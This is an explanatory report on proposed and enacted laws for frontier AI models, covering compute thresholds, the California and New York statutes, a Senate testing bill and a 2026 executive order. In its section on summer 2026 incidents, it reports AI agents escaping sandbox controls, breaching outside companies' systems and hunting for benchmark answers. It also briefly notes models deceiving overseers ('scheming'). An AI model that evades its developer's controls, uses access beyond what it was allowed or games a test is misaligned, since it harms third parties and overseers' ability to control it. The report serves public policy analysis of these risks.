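# Laws proposed for advanced AI and how far the public debates them

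## What the proposed rules cover and how public debate can be measured

Since 2023, legislatures in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have considered laws aimed at the most capable artificial intelligence systems rather than at particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. The proposals range from published safety plans and independent audits to bans. Some have become law, including the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on the makers of the largest models, and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) lists the state laws and their sponsors. The US Congress has moved more slowly. On 4 December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it still had no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final bill.

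### Which models the rules cover

Nearly all of these proposals apply to "frontier models". In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a broad mass of data and can then take on many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested starting with models trained using more computation than some very high threshold.

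Lawmakers have mostly defined advanced AI by the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk".

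The number counts every arithmetic operation that the computers perform over the whole of training. It is a total and not a speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to get it. One starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of the peak actually achieved

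The other method multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At that peak, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about a week and 10^26 in about ten weeks. Real runs take longer because no cluster sustains its peak.

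What to include in the total is less settled. Developers refine a model with further training after the main run, and SB 53 counts all of it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only the main run, arguing that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and that regulators could not sensibly re-measure every adjusted version. That argument no longer holds up well. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on this later stage.

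### Why count computation at all

Heim and Koessler give largely practical reasons for regulating models by the number of operations used to train them, even though the worry is about what a model can do. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. A company that cuts computation to stay under the threshold ends up, other things equal, with a weaker model. The threshold also leaves out small firms because training runs large enough to reach it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million and one of 10^25 costs $7 million, using optimistic rental prices and leaving out staff.

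California's earlier bill, SB 1047, defined the models it covered as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run just above 10^26 operations would have cost too little to be covered.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that computation is "a very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had contributed to the 2023 frontier paper, was harsher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

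Two developments support her view. Training methods keep improving, so the same ability needs fewer operations each year. Developers also now get a good deal of extra performance by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the EU's Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code covers this extra computation. SB 53 doesn't cover it either. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take 10^24 in another that works longer on its answers.

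Another difficulty is that a threshold may cover more models than a small regulator can handle, which is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed 33 models up to mid-2025 whose training compute it estimated at or above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Many of the estimates are rough, and only two of the models with a numerical estimate were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. No technical finding settles whether to raise the threshold to limit regulators' workload or lower it to account for better algorithms.

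Much depends on what happens when a model crosses a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, and from risk thresholds, which are based on the expected harm. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, then test the model to decide what its developer must do. That seems right, because compute is a crude measure, and its mistakes matter less when a company only has to file a report than when it is forbidden to release a model.

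### The harms the rules are aimed at

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

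The first of these, weapons assistance, concerns people who want to do harm but lack the skill. The law excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, so only the help a model adds counts. A cyberattack may or may not involve a malicious user. Loss of control doesn't require one. It happens when the system does something that the people responsible for it did not want and they fail to prevent it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed all three as dangerous capabilities, along with mass-produced, personally tailored disinformation, which SB 53's definition omits.

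A compute threshold covers some of these harms better than others. Anderljung and colleagues cite early warnings about chemical weapons, one of which came from a narrow drug-discovery system that found over 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Their definition excludes such a system because it is not a foundation model, and they would leave it to more targeted laws.

### The incidents of summer 2026

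Until 2026, loss of control appeared mostly in forecasts and laboratory tests. That July, OpenAI was internally testing its models' skill at cyberattack, with some safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, taking many steps with software tools without a person directing each one. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the episode mainly to a research model used only internally.

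OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. Early accounts agreed that the agents were trying to do well on a test. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These accounts are somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but they offer very little reassurance that the agents can be controlled.

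OpenAI's technical report of 26 August made the episode look less like a single accident. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and OpenAI judged it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs and that its agents had also entered other outside systems. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, cites a Reuters report that a customer of a second company, Modal, was among the victims.

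Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public depends largely on the company's own account of the preceding weeks.

OpenAI was not alone. At the end of July its rival Anthropic reported that its models had likewise broken out of test environments and gained access to systems on three occasions, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Sponsors of several federal bills have since cited the summer's events, among them those of a bill on AI agents in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

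The July intrusion fits two of the categories in SB 53's definition: a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But nothing in these accounts indicates that it caused close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### When a rule takes hold

A law can apply before a developer trains a model, before the developer releases it, while people are using it, or after it has caused harm. Most of the proposed rules fit one of these stages, though a few can apply at more than one.

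| Point | Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Ban on superintelligence | No company may build AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. |
| Before training | Treaty | States accept common limits on AI development and some way of checking on one another. |
| Before training | Notification | A developer tells a public authority that a planned model will cross the compute threshold. |
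| Before release | Safety framework | A developer writes and publishes its plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. |
| Before release | Government testing | A public body examines the model for dangerous capabilities. |
| Before release | Licensing | The developer waits for a public authority's approval; some versions apply before training too. |
| Before release and during use | Independent audit | An outside body checks whether the developer follows its safety framework or the law. |
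| Before release and during use | Independent verification organisation (IVO) | A private body with a government licence judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. |
| During use | Incident reporting | The developer tells an authority about specified failures, such as stolen model weights (the parameters that make up the model) or loss of control. |
| During use | Shutdown powers | The developer must be able to switch the system off, or the government may order it to. |
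| After harm | Liability | Whoever is legally responsible pays for the damage. |

The table leaves out preemption, where US federal law displaces state law, because preemption determines which government may write a rule, not when the rule applies.

The July intrusion exposed a weakness in this scheme, because the main model involved was neither in training nor on sale. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, so a duty that begins at deployment would have come too late. The statute partly addresses this by also requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. "During use" has to include the developer's own use, because the best-documented failure so far happened there.

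### Four things "public debate" can mean

People often mean different things when they say that the public is or is not debating these rules. At least four meanings are worth separating, because each needs different evidence and a high reading on one is weak evidence about the others.

Concern is the worry about AI that people express in ordinary opinion polls. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, for example, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Agreeing takes a respondent no effort, and the wording of the question can change the result. The answer also doesn't show support for any particular rule, since someone who finds the pace too fast might want a treaty, a tax or just better AI products.

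Salience is the priority people give an issue relative to other issues. The best evidence comes from open-ended survey questions that ask people to name the country's most important problems. Asking whether the government should make AI safety a priority does not measure salience, because people can say yes without weighing it against other issues. Campaign advertising is only indirect evidence, because it shows what candidates believe will move voters.

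Knowledge of the proposals means being able to recognise a bill or say roughly what it would do. Surveys can test this with questions that have right and wrong answers. Asking only whether people have heard of a bill gives inflated figures, because some people say yes even when they haven't. Careful pollsters include an invented bill to estimate how many do this. Polls that describe a measure in a sentence and then report large majorities for it measure reactions to the description, not knowledge of the measure.

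Argument means people giving reasons for and against a specific rule and answering one another. Polls don't capture this, but researchers can study hearing transcripts, news coverage, campaign debates and letters to legislators, and count how often a speaker names a particular provision, gives a reason and receives a reply. It also matters who is speaking. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued for liability with "if you break it, you pay for it", and the law professor Paul Ohm responded with what existing law might already allow. This was an argument about a rule, but it was between a senator and an expert witness rather than among members of the public.

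A debate is thin when many people hold a view on AI but few know or argue about the proposed rules. Surveys showing that a good share of voters can tell the main proposals apart would be evidence against the claim that the debate is thin, as would a record of candidates and citizens disputing the proposals in detail. High salience alone would not, because a voter can consider AI the most important issue and still have no opinion on whether a developer should need an audit or a licence.

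## Government testing and licensing before release

Licensing was among the first rules that Congress discussed for frontier models. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for specific rules (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass set tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and that independent auditors check the results.

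Altman wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and didn't think the models of 2023 needed them. He also wanted to leave start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects alone. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to do that, but that he preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe.

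The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, in which a developer argues that the benefits outweigh the harms and qualified outsiders check the argument. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence, but she still opposed a new agency. Graham favoured one, as did Senators Durbin, Welch and Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't yet imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology.

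### What a licence would involve

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea in more detail. An ordinary regulator fines a company after it breaks a rule, whereas a company must get a licence before it acts. The paper distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles approval to sell a drug, from a licence to develop one at all. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a training run.

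Licences for development are rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues give American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. They thought AI might need the same treatment because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use models internally long before selling them. But they considered licensing too burdensome for the systems of 2023 and reserved it for activities where large-scale harm was plausible and lighter rules looked inadequate.

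They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and an April survey in which 70% did. Respondents were reacting to a pollster's description, so neither figure measures how much they knew about licensing.

On 8 September 2023 the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation. Licensing is the first of its five parts, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body and seek a licence from it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, quotes the conditions: risk management,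 testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents.

The senators went further than Altman. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), their plan would have required companies to have a licence to work on models like GPT-4, which was already on the market. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

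### The 2025 bill, step by step

On 29 September 2025, the two senators introduced a narrower measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but the threshold could become outdated as training methods improve.

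Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every covered developer must take part, and the duty starts early, since the definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to begin a training run. On request, the developer must hand over whatever the programme needs. This may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
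- the model weights
- the interface engine or other software that runs it
- details of its training and architecture.

The department would then run standardised and classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testing team would have to be as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and attack the model at least as hard as it expects real attackers to. The bill also calls for outside assessments where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

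The list of adverse incidents is much wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk, and it has no minimum for casualties or financial damage. It includes loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets. Loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that would include an ordinary chatbot that ignores a request. Such a broad list does little harm in a research programme, but it would be a poor test for refusing a licence.

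No one may deploy a covered system without meeting the duties to participate and hand over material. Breaking any of these rules carries a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, ten weeks of fines would roughly equal Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of a training run at the threshold.

Congress would still decide on permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send it a detailed plan for federal oversight, based on the test results, and update the plan every year. The plan must include recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and proposals for monitoring the use of AI hardware. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

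### Why the bill creates a test and not a licence

Under the bill, a developer that participates and supplies what the department requests may deploy its model. The bill contains no procedure for granting clearance, and no clause lets the Secretary refuse because a model did badly. A company could receive a report describing serious dangers and release the model the next day without breaching the bill's terms. Some press coverage nevertheless described the bill as a licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), for example, reported fines for each day that a tool operates "without government clearance".

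The 2025 bill makes testing mandatory. The 2023 framework proposed a licence, but on licensing the 2025 bill only requires the Secretary to advise Congress.

In practice, the testing requirement could work like a licensing requirement. The bill doesn't define "participate" or set a deadline for the department to finish its tests. An official might be able to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material and treating the developer as not yet in compliance. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the information duties and fines together make "a de facto regulatory scheme", which would be sure to grow into active regulation. That prediction may be right, but a company facing open-ended delay could at least argue in court that Congress had given the department no power to block a release.

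Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill. The White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, as Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action on 22 June 2026, nearly nine months later.

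### The executive order of June 2026

By then the White House had made its own arrangement for early access to models. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May. The main change was to the government's time with a model, which fell from up to 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

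The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

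Participation is voluntary for developers. The order places its duties on the agencies, and a company that stays out owes no fine. The government's early access can last up to 30 days, but this period does not oblige anyone to wait. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also reads the order as encouraging early access without requiring it. Section 3(c) restrains the agencies, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

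The order is also narrower than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It sorts models by what they can do, which is closer to what Altman said he preferred in 2023, but it counts only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen. Because the measuring process is classified, outsiders will find it hard to debate whether the government has set the threshold correctly.

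### The objections

Some observers suspected Altman's motives straight away. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described his testimony as a smart manoeuvre, because a company that expects regulation benefits from welcoming it and helping to shape it. The worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A licence can protect large companies by costing more than their smaller rivals can afford. Officials who depend on a company to explain its technology may also come to share its views. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged both dangers, and several contributors to their paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They suggested subsidising smaller developers, using independent experts, involving a broad range of interest groups in rulemaking and making former regulators wait before working for the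 companies they had regulated.

The record only partly supports the idea that big companies want licences to keep out competitors. IBM opposed a new agency in 2023, and in 2026 some in the industry tried to shorten even voluntary access. But regulatory capture can happen without companies planning it. A high compute threshold is a reasonable answer to concerns about compliance costs, since a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run can afford the paperwork. But the 2025 bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a start-up that heavily adapted another company's large model would owe the same duties and face the same minimum fine. Better drafting could fix this, but influence over officials is harder to prevent, and companies have more to gain from it when officials can refuse a release than when they can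 only write a report.

Another objection is that the tests are not good enough to base a legal decision on. Anderljung and colleagues said in 2023 that no robust, comprehensive set of evaluations existed, and they warned that premature rules could lock in bad methods. This objection is weaker against the bill, which would gather evidence first and let Congress decide later whether to require licences. It still applies to a full licensing system, which would need a pass mark from the start. Testing also creates risks. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that a government running aggressive tests would need to contain the models it examined. It would also need to guard any weights it received. The executive order makes access subject to protections for cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider risk. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no security standard for the material that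 developers hand over.

Good testers are scarce, and the government would have to compete with the companies for them. The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out, and 90 days is very little time to assemble a team that can match sophisticated attackers. Supporters can answer that the Energy Department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, with their classified facilities and scientists, and that the Secretary's plan would tell Congress what further resources the work needs. Montgomery's alternative of relying on existing agencies met the same difficulty in 2023, when Senator Christopher Coons objected that those agencies lacked both resources and legal powers. The executive order gives the main judgement to the NSA, which has deep expertise in cybersecurity, but this is partly why it covers so little else. Neither the bill nor the order fully answers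 the objection about expertise.​

An agency can revoke the licence of a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, concluded in 2023 that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Altman wanted to protect open-source work, but only below the threshold. Under the bill, publishing a covered model counts as deployment, so its developer must take part in testing first. That would give officials some warning, but they still couldn't prevent the release. A true licence requirement could prevent it, but would face the objection Quartz raised in 2023 that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech.

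Finally, a check before release can miss a model that never leaves the company, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Like California's law, the bill counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access, so its ban on deployment would not have applied. The duties to participate and hand over material are broader. If the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, the department could have asked for its weights and tested it while it was still in the laboratory, but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop using it. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed development licences partly for this situation, and the events of summer 2026 strengthened their case. It is much less certain that an inspector would have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

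## Published safety plans: California and New York

California's legislature had already gone further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on releases. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of very serious harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents. New York has since rewritten its own law along similar lines.

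### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to meet many of its duties before training a model. They would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol", roughly equivalent to the safety framework in later laws. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down, precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

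Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime for a person. Other similarly serious harms also counted.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not go ahead with the release or use.

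No official had to approve anything, so this was not licensing. The company would make its own judgement, and the Attorney General could sue if he thought it had failed to take reasonable care. A court would have considered, among other things, how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of rivals with equally powerful models. A developer could not have known in advance exactly what would satisfy a court. That uncertainty was a drawback, although companies in many other industries face it under the ordinary law of negligence.

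The bill would also have required owners of very large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model, ask what the computation was for, and be able to cut off that customer's access.

### The veto and the expert report

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and said that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also argued that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions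 of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

These objections imply different changes to the law. If small models are dangerous, it should cover more developers, but if basic functions don't need strict standards, it should demand less of those it covers. The setting matters a great deal when a company uses AI for hiring or lending, but much less when a model could help someone build a weapon, since that person won't be using it in a setting the state supervises. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that there was no way to enforce restrictions on use against users, "let alone on the systems themselves". Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

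California then sought advice from a group of outside experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says SB 53 adopts key elements of the group's report. The act's opening findings, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, cite the group's work and say that more openness would give policymakers better evidence and help them recognise good safety practice. They call whistleblower protection and public information "key instruments" for achieving this, and describe incident reports as a way to monitor models after release. The act partly answered Newsom's demand for evidence, because a disclosure law could produce some of the information a stricter law would need.

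SB 53 was weaker than earlier proposals. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it left out their "kill switch" and third-party audits. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the advocacy groups behind the bill. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states.

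### The two California bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and of expensive adaptations of them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before training | Security measures, a safety protocol and reasonable care | No duty until training has begun |
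| Release | Illegal if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Legal if the developer publishes a transparency report and keeps to its own framework |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Liability | The Attorney General can seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Civil penalties; other laws still apply |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment |
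| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical harm | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, then 30% for later violations, if the breach causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

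On coverage, SB 53 moved further from what Newsom had asked for. It kept the compute threshold he had criticised and added a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that to later legislation. But the burden on companies changed, since crossing the threshold now meant publishing documents rather than defending a lawsuit over reasonable care.

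A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. SB 53 doesn't set the threshold for dangerous capabilities or the required strength of the safeguards, so a company may release a model that meets its own standards, even if those standards are low. In place of SB 1047's duty to prevent harm, SB 53 has only a sentence in its findings stating that safety will partly depend on developers taking "due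 care".

SB 53's fines are also smaller. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's large category, and a smaller share for the rest. One advantage of SB 53 is that California can fine a company for a missing document or a broken promise before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only once a breach had caused harm or an imminent threat.

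### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting is meant to warn the government about near misses as well as disasters. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such an incident could involve a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incidents" much more narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

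The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much this leaves out. Press accounts of it describe no deaths or injuries, so the loss of control alone would not have required a report. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, but it could have argued that getting around a network barrier isn't deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. SB 1047's definition would have fitted better, assuming the models were large enough for the bill to cover, because they had acted in a way nobody requested and OpenAI's controls had failed. The bill's ban on dangerous uses exempted "reasonable evaluation", so it might not have stopped the test, but OpenAI would have owed a duty of reasonable care since before it trained the models.

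Large developers must send the state summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries might have revealed the problem earlier, but they can only include what a company has assessed, and OpenAI missed several warning signs before July.

### How disclosure is meant to change conduct

SB 53 relies on published safety plans to put pressure on companies, partly by making their promises enforceable. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as the act's findings acknowledge, but under SB 53 a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A large developer that promises outside testing before release and then skips it can now be fined.

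The obvious weakness is that the company writes its own commitments. It is hard to prove that anyone has broken a vague commitment, so a developer with a precise and demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a rival with a vague one. The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a commitment, release a model the following week and publish the change afterwards. The transparency report due at release might reveal this, because it must summarise the steps taken under the framework.

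Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. Every large developer must address the same ten subjects, so a journalist, customer or competitor can look for the one with the weakest safeguards. But a company that sees its rivals promising less may decide to promise less itself. Companies may also define dangerous capabilities differently, which makes their results hard to compare. They may remove trade secrets and information that could compromise security, although they must generally describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders don't see the incident reports or the summaries on internal use, because both are exempt from California's public records law.

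Without a compulsory audit, the state may have to rely on employees to learn that a company's published account is false. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and normally inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

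These protections apply only to staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who comes across a problem while training a model. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Someone outside the safety team who sees a serious danger but no breach of the law therefore has the least protection. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't mention journalists, so an employee who goes to the press can't rely on it.

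### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came to resemble California's law, but less directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but she wrote in her approval memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had agreed with legislative leaders to amend it in the new year.

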